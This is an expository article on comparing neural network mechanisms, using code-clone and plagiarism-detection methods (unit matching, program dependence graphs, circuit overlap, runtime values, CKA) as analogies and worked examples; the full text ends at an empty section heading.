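The layer has two hidden units, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 3). Swapping the units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (3, 2), and the sum stays the same. Multiplying a unit's input weight by any positive c and dividing its output weight by c also leaves the sum unchanged, because relu(cx) = c·relu(x). Doing this to the swapped units, with c = 3 for the first and c = 4 for the second, gives input weights (−3, 4) and output weights (1, 0.5).

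Both versions compute f for every x, but someone who compared their raw weights would conclude that the networks have nothing in common. A common way to compare two lists of numbers is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the weights (1, −1, 2, 3) and (−3, 4, 1, 0.5), it is about −0.18.

Normalisation fixes this. First, we rescale each unit so that its input weight has size 1, and adjust its output weight to compensate. The second version then has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (3, 2). Next, we sort the units by input weight, largest first. Both versions now have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 3), so their cosine similarity is 1.

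Another symmetry appears when two linear steps have no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. Suppose a network stores its inputs x and y in separate internal units and adds them with output weights (1, 1). A second network stores (x + y)/√2 in one unit and (y − x)/√2 in the other, with output weights (√2, 0). Both return x + y, and the second network's internal axes are the first's turned by 45 degrees. Yet deleting units one at a time would show that the first network needs both units and the second needs only one. Multiplying each network's two steps together gives (1, 1) for both, which removes a difference that reordering and rescaling units can't.

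In a linear network, any reversible change of internal coordinates leaves the function unchanged, provided the next layer undoes it. Much the same is true of a transformer's residual stream, because it only carries numbers between components. So the fifth coordinate of one model's residual stream may have nothing to do with the fifth coordinate of another's.

### Matching units between networks

Sorting works for exact copies, but small differences in the weights can change the order, and networks trained from different seeds don't have exactly equal weights. Suppose one network has two units with input weights (0.50, 0.9) and (0.51, −0.9), and another has (0.51, 0.9) and (0.50, −0.9). The units with the same second weight clearly correspond, but sorting by the first weight pairs each with the wrong partner.

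Researchers therefore search for the best pairing directly. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three ways to do it:

- Run both networks on the same data and pair the units whose activations are most alike. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing for each layer.
- Pair the units so that the two sets of weights are as close as possible. This is harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of the next. The method improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It needs no data and usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but may miss the best pairing.
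- Start from the second method's answer and use training to look for an ordering that makes the average of the two networks perform well. This gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

To test a pairing, they reordered one network to match the other and mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If A and B are the two sets after matching, and L is the loss (a measure of a network's error), the barrier between them is

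$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)A + \lambda B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(A) + L(B)\big)$$

A barrier of zero means that no mixture does worse than the two networks do on average. The ReLU layer shows why alignment matters. Averaging its two versions without aligning them gives input weights (−1, 1.5) and output weights (1.5, 1.75). For x = 1, the averaged network returns 2.625, while both originals return 2. For x = −1, it returns 1.5, while both originals return 3. If both versions are normalised first, their average returns the same outputs as the originals.

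On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods reduced the barrier between independently trained networks to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero for ResNets, a common design for image recognition, only after making the networks much wider than usual. On the larger ImageNet collection, the barrier fell by 67%. They also built an artificial case in which no reordering removes the barrier, though they don't think ordinary training leads to such solutions. Failing to find a reordering that removes the barrier is little evidence that none exists, because a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 possible orderings.

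Later work found more limits. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that alignment of ResNets works better as they get wider and worse as they get deeper. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises the original procedure for merging more than two networks, which matches each network to the average of the others. Before alignment, that average may be a bad network, as in the ReLU example, which would make it a poor target. The paper merges networks in pairs instead, which takes more computation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes efforts to avoid alignment altogether by designing networks without these symmetries and finding conditions under which independently trained networks mix well as they are.

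A low barrier is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because it measures how well the mixtures perform and does not directly measure the steps they carry out. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) mentions a 2023 study that related barriers to mechanisms. But that study described a mechanism in terms of which input changes leave a model's predictions unchanged, which is still a description of behaviour. By that standard, the summing loop and the formula would probably count as the same mechanism.

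### What normalisation cannot settle for networks

The basic idea of normalisation should carry over from code to networks. A researcher should remove known symmetries before saying that two networks differ. For exact copies, this can be enough to show that the networks are the same, as in the ReLU example.

However, independently trained networks are rarely exact rearrangements of each other. CCFinder can find that two files have nothing in common, but a matching algorithm pairs every unit with some partner even if the two networks do unrelated things, so the pairing is not evidence of a match. Researchers also need to report how much difference remains after alignment and compare it with the amount that remains between networks they know to be different.

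Matching units one to one also assumes that the unit is the right piece to match. In the example with the rotated axes, one network keeps x + y in a single unit and the other spreads it over two, so no pairing of single units is correct. Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that the activations of two trained networks may similarly be related by linear maps other than reorderings, which could explain why their methods fail on narrow networks.

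Code also has a grammar, which a detector can use to distinguish keywords such as `while` from names such as `windowSize`. Even this takes work for each language. In *CCFinderSW*, Semura, Yoshida and colleagues tried to cover the comment rules of 175 languages with one flexible scheme and managed 166. A network's architecture is a partial substitute for a grammar, because it determines which changes to the weights are exact symmetries. These rules also differ between architectures. GPT-2's MLP neurons use GELU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU, so the rescaling trick doesn't work on them. But the architecture doesn't determine whether the difference between a weight of 0.31 in one network and 0.29 in another is trivial. Schleimer and colleagues saw the same problem with images and sound, where near-identical copies can have completely different bits, so someone must extract the features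 that matter before exact matching can work.

Too much normalisation makes different things look alike. Nocte raised the similarity of unrelated student programs by a small amount on the two larger sets and a negligible amount on the other two. The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Suppose someone normalising the ReLU layer also sets the output weights to size 1, thinking that scale doesn't matter. The layer then computes relu(x) + relu(−x), the absolute value of x. Normalising 5·relu(x) + relu(−x) in the same way gives the same function, although for x = 1 the first layer originally returned 2 and the second returned 5. Running each network on the same inputs before and after normalisation would catch this error.

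Normalisation can also destroy evidence of copying. Maisch and colleagues object to one way of preprocessing student code because it would hide the quirks that investigators use to prove misconduct. A fine-tuned network usually keeps its base model's units in their original order, so checking that order before sorting the units can help show whether one network is a copy of another.

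## Matching program graphs and neural circuits

A detector that compares program dependence graphs (PDGs) has less to normalise because the graphs leave out layout, names and the order of unrelated statements. *GPLAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) presents a plagiarism detector based on these graphs.

In their graphs, each node is a basic statement with a type, such as declaration, assignment, control or return. Each edge is a control or data dependency. A control edge goes from a condition to a statement if the condition determines whether that statement runs. A data edge goes from statement A to statement B if A may set a variable that B may use, and the program can get from A to B without setting the variable again.

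The summing loop makes a small example:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        s = s + i;
    return s;
}
```

Its graph has nine nodes: the declarations of `n`, `s` and `i`, the assignments `s = 0`, `i = 1` and `s = s + i`, the condition `i <= n`, the increment `i++`, and the return. The condition has control edges to `s = s + i` and `i++`. The return has data edges from both `s = 0` and `s = s + i`, because the loop may not run at all. No edge connects `s = 0` and `i = 1`, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

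### Five ways to disguise a copy

Liu and colleagues list five things a plagiarist can do to a copied procedure without breaking it, and judge which kinds of comparison would still recognise the copy:

| Disguise | Text | Syntax tree | Tokens | PDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing layout or comments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming identifiers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering statements | No | No | Partly | Yes |
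| Replacing control structures, such as `for` with `while` | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Inserting code that has no effect | No | No | No | Yes |

The first four disguises usually leave the graph unchanged. A plagiarist can safely reorder only statements that don't depend on each other, and a `for` loop has the same dependencies as the equivalent `while` loop. Inserted code adds nodes, but the larger graph still contains the original. The last row concerns code inserted into the middle of a copied passage. MOSS can still match a passage when code is added around it, because the passage's fingerprints remain.

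To test GPlag, the team spent two hours disguising `join`, a 667-line Unix program, until neither MOSS nor JPlag detected the copying. GPlag still found all six procedures that were large enough to compare, in less than a tenth of a second. The test favoured GPlag, because the team kept inserting statements wherever MOSS or JPlag found a match. But it shows that changes that defeat token matching can leave a program's dependencies intact.

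If n(n + 1)/2 replaced the loop, GPlag would not match the two versions, because the formula's graph has only two nodes, the declaration of `n` and the return. An engineer looking for every function that does the same job would count this as a miss, but an interpretability researcher who wants to distinguish the loop from the formula would not.

### How much of the graph has to match

Requiring the whole original graph to appear in the suspect program would be too strict. If a program counts with `i` in one loop and `j` in another, a plagiarist may be able to use `i` for both. This merges two nodes into one, so the copy's graph no longer contains the whole original graph.

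GPlag therefore accepts a partial match. A graph g is γ-isomorphic to a graph g′ if a part of g containing at least a fraction γ of its nodes exactly matches a part of g′, including the node types and edges. GPlag sets γ to 0.9 by default, so at least 18 nodes of a 20-node procedure must match. Liu and colleagues chose this value because they thought altering a tenth of the graph without causing errors was almost as much work as rewriting the code. They didn't measure how much plagiarists change.

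The test is also asymmetric, because it measures the match relative to the size of the original. A 20-node original can match part of a 200-node suspect, but a 200-node original can't match a 20-node suspect.

Finding one graph inside another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Procedures are usually small, and node types narrow the search because an assignment can match only another assignment. Some pairs can still take hours. GPlag therefore first discards unlikely pairs by comparing how many nodes of each type they have, then spends at most 100 seconds on each remaining pair. In a test comparing the text viewer `less` with an exact copy of itself, this filter cut the time from about 20 minutes to 7 seconds but lost 11 of the 125 matches. The tested version also ignored control edges to save time.

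Other detectors search the graph differently. Jens Krinke's 2001 method starts from pairs of similar nodes and follows matching paths outwards to a set length. Gabel, Jiang and Su (2008) avoid most of the graph matching by mapping pieces of the PDG back to syntax trees, which they compare using DECKARD's lists of counts. In *Rethinking Dependence Clones*, Henderson and Podgurski looked for every pattern that recurs within a program. One Java program of 70,000 lines had more than 700 million patterns that occurred at least five times, so they drew a random sample of 100, about as many as a developer could review in a day.

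### Circuits have fewer labels and less certain edges

A neural circuit is also a graph, so a researcher could in principle run GPlag's test on two circuits. But circuits and program dependence graphs (PDGs) contain different information.

GPlag uses about ten node types, but a circuit usually has only two, attention heads and MLP blocks. With so few types, a small circuit can fit into a large one in many meaningless ways. A chain of three heads would fit almost anywhere in a 12-layer transformer, because every head can read the output of heads in earlier layers.

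The edges differ too. PDG edges follow from the program's text by fixed rules. The analysis may have to be conservative, for example about pointers, but it produces the same graph every time. A circuit's edges are estimates. Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 possible connections between components, and a discovery method selects which to keep. One such method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time, replacing the activation sent along each with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC removes that connection.

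The resulting circuit depends on the prompts, the method and how much change counts as "barely". Makou and colleagues found that moving that threshold one step up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three. They also found that EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, chose substantially different edges from ACDC, even when the circuits were the same size.

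### Overlap and containment

Circuit studies often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Containment instead divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in one circuit, so the result depends on which circuit that is. GPlag's test is directional in the same way.

If a 20-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 100-edge one, its containment is 20/20, or 1.0. The overlap is only 20/100, or 0.2, because the denominator includes the larger circuit's other 80 edges. Someone who saw only the overlap would probably conclude that the circuits had little in common. This is a particular risk when comparing models of different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that larger Pythia models tended to have larger circuits on all four of the tasks it studied.

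Both measures also need a baseline. If two circuits each take a random 10% of the same 1,000 edges, they have 100 edges each and share about 10, so their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05. If each takes 30%, they share about 90 edges out of 510, and the overlap rises to about 0.18 even though the circuits are no more related.

Discovery methods select some kinds of components more often than others, which can raise the baseline much further. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that EAP-IG circuits in two Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks. If two circuits each contained 22 of those 26 blocks, chosen at random, they would share about 19 and have an overlap of about 0.73, even if their tasks were unrelated.

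### Changing the method can matter more than changing the task

Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, science questions and the task with John and Mary. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

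The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. When Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another method, relevance patching, on the same task, the overlap was only 0.23. Someone comparing two models' circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

The overlap of 0.56 is weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit did. Many of the shared components may be needed for almost everything the model does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text.

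Teachers who use plagiarism detectors can exclude the starter code they gave to the whole class. The equivalent for networks would be to remove components that also appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks, but this may leave little. Li and Subramani disabled the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This damaged the intended task much more than the others only when that task was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%.

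Comparing individual neurons has the opposite problem. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by about 29 points more than disabling another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A neuron-level comparison of two models could therefore depend heavily on which prompts the researcher used.

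### Different edges, same computation

Circuits can also differ when the computation stays the same, as they did when Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were in a copying task. Each prompt has five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target next. The team used four bands of token frequency and a control that drew tokens from all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

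The circuits in Pythia-1.4b were less specialised than they first looked. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, but circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the difference appeared even when the band didn't change. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.385 means that each contains about 56% of the other's edges. If a researcher required 90% of the edges to match, by analogy with GPlag, two circuits with this overlap would not count as a match, even though they came from the same model and the same band.

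A better test is whether a circuit still works on prompts from another band. The team kept the activations along a circuit's own edges and replaced the activations along all other edges with values from corrupted prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. The gap was also two to three percentage points in the other four models.

Most of the circuits also shared a core set of edges. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Including every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all the models above 70 million parameters. Many different circuits can explain the same behaviour, as in the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

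However, the results differed by direction, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on prompts with more common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on prompts with rarer tokens. The rare-token circuits were larger and tended to contain more of the other circuits' edges, which can be seen by measuring containment but not overlap.

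To check that the procedure did not always report a shared mechanism, the team also built a case with two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with a cue either to copy the answer from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse.

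In these six models, circuits scored 99.9% on the rule they came from and 58% on the other. Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits of the same rule and 0.21 between circuits of different rules. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where they are this distinct.

Makou and colleagues also found that source-level evaluation, a common way of evaluating circuits, makes them look much more complete than they are. It keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit. For the core common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In Pythia-70m the difference was 22 points. A researcher using source-level evaluation could therefore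 conclude that two circuits were each sufficient for a task when both relied on connections outside the circuit.

The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, and the circuits again transferred well between bands. But both tasks are simple, and all the pretrained models belong to one family.

### When a circuit fails on a variant of its task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found much more variation within a task. They created variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the subject matter. They then tested whether circuits containing 5% of a model's edges worked on another variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

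Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

One of the tasks is entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

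This conflicts less with the results of Makou and colleagues than it seems. Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, whereas Rai and colleagues made changes that might require extra steps, such as naming three people instead of two. The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task also involves copying from an earlier repetition, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

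The studies also set different standards. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever performance fell by more than the noise they estimated from their test prompts. By that standard, the 72% score in Pythia-1.4b might count as a failure in one direction, but Makou and colleagues attribute the score to the sizes of the circuits.

Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, the two may only share some parts, or the 5% limit may have excluded edges that the second variant needs. Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but only seven pairs showed it. Four of those involved sentences like the one about John and Mary, so that task may have several circuits rather than one.

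Successful transfer can also mislead. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than disabling every component. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, while 70% were in just one.

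A circuit can work on two sets of prompts because it contains a separate mechanism for each. The whole network, for example, would pass every transfer test, so researchers should report a circuit's size along with how well it transfers.

### Pairing heads between models

All these tests compare circuits within one model, where head 3 in layer 5 is the same head in both circuits. To compare circuits from two models, we first have to decide which heads correspond. The unit-matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues assume that the networks have the same layout. That assumption fails for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, because the medium model has twice as many layers and 16 heads in each layer instead of 12.

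Matching heads by number doesn't work. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) lists the five heads that contribute most to the John and Mary task in each of six models. In Pythia-160M they are in layers 1, 3, 7, 8 and 11, and in Pythia-1.4B they are in layers 0, 10, 12, 15 and 23. In Qwen2.5-7B all five are in layer 0. Groups of heads in Qwen share some of their parts, so disabling a shared part affects the whole group. These five may therefore be one unit counted five times.

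Relative depth is a better but still rough guide. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured the attention of each head, grouped the heads by depth and compared the profiles between models. The agreement was 0.99 between a base model and one derived from it, 0.82 between different families with the same architecture, and 0.37 between different architectures. Shuffling the heads first reduced it to about zero. A close match in these profiles doesn't show that two particular heads have the same function.

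Some methods can show that two models are similar in some respect without identifying which head in one corresponds to which in the other. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the heads used for different languages within each model, and doesn't match head positions between architectures. Sun and Toneva's congruity measure compares representations instead of heads.

To match the circuits themselves, a researcher could give the heads types, like the nodes of a PDG. No published study seems to have combined all of these steps, but most of them have been standard practice for some time:

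1. Run the same tests on every head in both circuits. For example, check whether it attends to a repeated name, or copies the name it attends to.
2. Disable each head to check that it contributes to the task.
3. Combine heads with the same role into one node, because one model may use two heads where another uses five.
4. Use patching to find out which roles depend on which others, and draw those edges.

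Suppose model A has two heads that detect the repeated name, four that block attention to it and three that copy the other name, while model B has one, two and six of these heads. Both circuits reduce to the same chain of three nodes. If B also has heads that lower the score of the repeated name, its graph has a fourth node. The containment of A's nodes in B's is then 1.0, and the overlap is 3/4.

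This procedure can find only the roles that researchers thought to test for, and it can miss differences in how a head performs a role. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of the John and Mary task that differ in the order of the first two names. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small has the same general role in both versions, but the signals it reads differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. Matching this head by role would therefore be correct as a general description but wrong as a more detailed one.

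### The name circuit in other models

Researchers have compared the circuit for the John and Mary task across several models, mostly by matching components by role. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that GPT-2 small's circuit also appears in GPT-2 medium with "minor differences", but one of these concerns the head with the largest effect on the answer. GPT-2 small has "negative" heads that attend to all the names and lower their scores, including the correct name's. In GPT-2 medium, one such head attends only to the repeated name, so lowering that name's score helps the model.

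The paper also reports a 78% overlap between the circuits for two tasks within GPT-2 medium, because the circuits share 25 of the 32 heads found in either. The 78% does not measure the similarity between the two models.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* studied the same task in Pythia models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The team first worked out the procedure that the smallest model used at the end of its training. They then looked for heads with the same roles in the larger models and at earlier points in training, and measured how much of each step those heads explained. The heads generally explained more than 50% of a step, and those that directly determine the answer explained more than 70%.

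These figures stayed fairly steady during training even though individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 started copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over. Someone comparing only head numbers would have concluded that the mechanism had changed. The larger models also had heads that detect duplicate tokens, which Pythia-160m's circuit lacked. Because the team started from the smallest model's procedure, their measurements are better at showing that the larger models contain it than at finding steps those models add.

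The Pythia models all learned from the same data, which might explain why their circuits are alike. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a Chinese model that has the same architecture but different training data. Both models had the circuit's three main kinds of head. GPT-2 also had negative name movers that CPM lacked, while CPM had a head that directly suppresses the repeated name. The circuits were similar even though CPM preferred the right name in only 84.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2.

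The agreement seems to weaken when the architectures differ more. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined several models with around one billion parameters and found that the heads carrying the signal differed between models, as did their type of attention pattern. So although the GPT-2 circuit was found in Pythia and CPM, a newer model with another architecture may not use it.

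## Comparing the values computed inside

Comparing circuits requires finding them first, and different discovery methods yield different circuits. A more direct approach is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their intermediate values. Software engineers do the same when two pieces of code look too different to match.

### Testing code on random inputs

The simplest tests compare only outputs. In *Automatic mining of functionally equivalent code fragments via random testing*, Jiang and Su (2009) apply such a test to whole programs with a tool called EQMiner. It extracts fragments of code, runs them on random inputs and groups the ones that produce the same outputs. EQMiner took several days of parallel processing to analyse the Linux kernel, and found many equivalent fragments that look too different to be copies.

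In *Scalable Detection of Similar Code*, Jiang traces the idea to a randomised test for polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so if two of them match at three points, they must be the same. Matching outputs give no such guarantee for ordinary code. For example, the Type-3 version of the summing loop, which skips 13, agrees with the original on every input below 13, so tests between 0 and 12 would not reveal the difference.

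Random tests can also produce different outputs from code that most engineers would call equivalent. The summing loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 agree for every n from 0 to 46,340. At 46,341, the product n(n + 1) no longer fits in a 32-bit integer, although the loop's sum still does. Random 32-bit inputs would nearly always fall outside that range, so a tool that used them would probably conclude that the loop and the formula differ.

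*Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018) reports that a similar approach had several limitations on Java systems. Random integers are easy to generate, but a Java fragment may need an object in a valid state, such as an open file. One alternative is to record each function's inputs and outputs while the program runs normally, but this covers only the cases that occur during those runs.

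### Values that survive a disguise

Output tests can find Type-4 clones, but we have to look at intermediate values to tell the loop from the formula. In *Program Characterization Using Runtime Values and Its Application to Software Plagiarism Detection*, Jhi, Jia and colleagues use these values as a birthmark, a property that may show where a program came from.

They found that some values are hard to remove without changing what a program does. In one of their examples, a loop multiplies y by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which produces 1, 2, 6 and 24. A disguised version stores y plus another variable instead of y. But it has to recover y before each multiplication, so 1, 2, 6 and 24 still appear in that order among the 22 values it computes.

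The method runs both programs on the same input and records the result of every arithmetic or logical instruction. It keeps only values calculated from the input and discards memory addresses, which can change from run to run. For JLex, a Java program, keeping only input-derived values left fewer than 7,000, about 1/250 of the original number. The team also compiled the original program with five optimisation settings and kept only the values that appeared in all five versions in the same order. The score is the fraction of these values that also appear, in order, in the suspect program, so, like containment, it can change if the two programs are swapped.

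Jhi and colleagues disguised JLex with 34 automatic tools and ran each version on 20 inputs. All 680 comparisons with the original scored 1.0, while 19 unrelated programs averaged 0.064. They also compared five XML parsers that different teams had written independently. Although the parsers do the same job, no pair scored above 0.23. The compression programs zip and gzip scored 1.0, which looked like a false alarm until the team found that both use code from the same library.

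Comparing internal values is closer to what an interpretability researcher needs, because it can distinguish programs that do the same job in different ways. But both programs must accept the same input. If someone takes a vision library from a face-recognition program and uses it to recognise movement, the two programs may have no suitable input in common. The method also reveals nothing about code that doesn't run on the chosen inputs, and short programs produce too few values for a reliable score.

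Filtering can lose important values too. In the summing loop, n determines only when the loop stops. The program doesn't calculate the running sums from n, so this filter would probably discard all of them.

Networks have a similar problem with untested inputs. If no test sentence repeats a name, comparing activations will reveal little about how either network handles repeated names. The heads that detect repeated names still produce activations on these sentences, but they have no repeated names to detect.

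### Comparing activations with CKA

Jhi and colleagues can match the value 24 in one program to the same value in another. Activations rarely match this exactly, because two networks can store the same information along different axes. Researchers therefore often check whether two sentences that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this into a score from 0 to 1. Let X be a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

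$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one network rise and fall with units in the other.

Suppose there are four inputs, each with two features, a and b, that are either 1 or −1. Across the inputs, a is (1, 1, −1, −1) and b is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their product ab, which is 1 when the features agree, is (1, −1, −1, 1). All three lists average to zero. The dot product of any list with itself is 4, and the dot product of any two different lists is 0.

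If one network has units for a and b and another has only a, then YᵀX is (4, 0), and the numerator is 16. The norms in the denominator are √32 and 4, so CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or 0.71. The same calculation gives these results for other invented pairs:

| First network | Second network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | the same, with the axes turned by 45 degrees | 1 |
| a, b | a | 0.71 |
| a, b | 10a, b | 0.71 |
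| a, b | a, ab | 0.50 |
| 10a, b | 10a, ab | 0.9999 |
| a, b | a, b, ab | 0.82 |

CKA is designed to ignore rotations, the order of the units, scaling of all the activations by the same number, and constants added to individual units. A later layer can easily undo most of these differences.

However, rescaling a single unit can change the CKA score, even though the next layer in a ReLU network can undo that too. The table gives 0.71 both for a network that has lost b completely and for one that still has both features but stores a at ten times the size. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that CKA can underestimate similarity in this way when networks differ by a transformation that affects the score.

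CKA can also overestimate similarity, because features with large values dominate the score. When one network has units a and b and the other has a and ab, CKA is 0.50. Making a ten times larger in both networks raises it to 0.9999, even though b and ab are as different as before. If the next layer uses only the smaller unit (b or ab), the networks could give different answers despite a nearly perfect score.

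Using too few inputs also raises the score. For two tables of independent random noise with p units and n inputs each, the expected CKA is roughly p/(p + n). The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, so noise of the same width would score about 0.88 with 100 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000. A CKA of 0.9 may therefore mean very little unless the researcher reports the number of inputs.

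### What shared inputs contribute

Even with plenty of data, two networks can look alike simply because they read the same inputs. The two in the table's last row have a CKA of 0.82, although one stores only its inputs, a and b, while the other has also computed the answer, which is whether a and b agree.

This is a particular problem in transformers, because the residual stream can carry information about the current token through many layers. If two sentences share most of their words, two networks may both give them similar activations, even if the networks go on to compute different things. Even a layer with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar activations.

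A common control is to shuffle the inputs, so that one network's activations for the first sentence are paired with the other's for the fifth, for example. This helps detect the effect of having too few inputs. But shuffling also removes all the similarity that comes from both networks reading the same text, so a score above the shuffled one may show only that both respond to that text.

A better control is to run untrained networks of the same design on the same inputs. Their score shows how much similarity the inputs and architecture produce alone. Trained networks known to solve the task by different methods would be an even better control. If the networks under study score no higher than those, their similarity isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

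### Attention heads across seeds

Bali and colleagues avoided the problem of different axes by comparing where attention heads attend. They trained 1,210 language models in 26 configurations, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. Each configuration had 50 seeds, except the two with 12 layers, which had five each.

A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table showing how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. Both models read the same tokens, so the rows and columns of their tables correspond. The team measured the cosine similarity of these tables, averaged it over 100 prompts, and used it to find each head's best match in the same layer of another model. A head's stability is its average best-match score across all the other seeds.

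Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and slightly wider in models with 8 heads per layer than in those with 16. Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models with little effect on performance. So a middle-layer circuit found in one seed may be hard to find in another, and the choice of optimizer may be part of the reason.

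The scores are harder to interpret than the trends, because Bali and colleagues don't subtract a baseline. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's table has the same first row. Suppose two heads each attend to one token at a time, and never to the same one after the first row. They would still score 0.2 on a five-token prompt, but 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. This effect may account for part of the sharp fall in stability as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

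Choosing the best match also favours layers with many similar heads. The team found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do. A head in layer 1 may therefore score highly because almost any head in that layer would match it. A model with 16 heads per layer also offers more chances of a good match than one with 8. Reporting how far the best match's score exceeds the average candidate's would help.

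The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, but this is weak evidence that networks with different heads still compute the same intermediate results. The team measured the stream with a form of CKA, which has a different baseline from the cosine similarity of attention patterns. The stream also carries information about the shared inputs.

### Matching neurons and features

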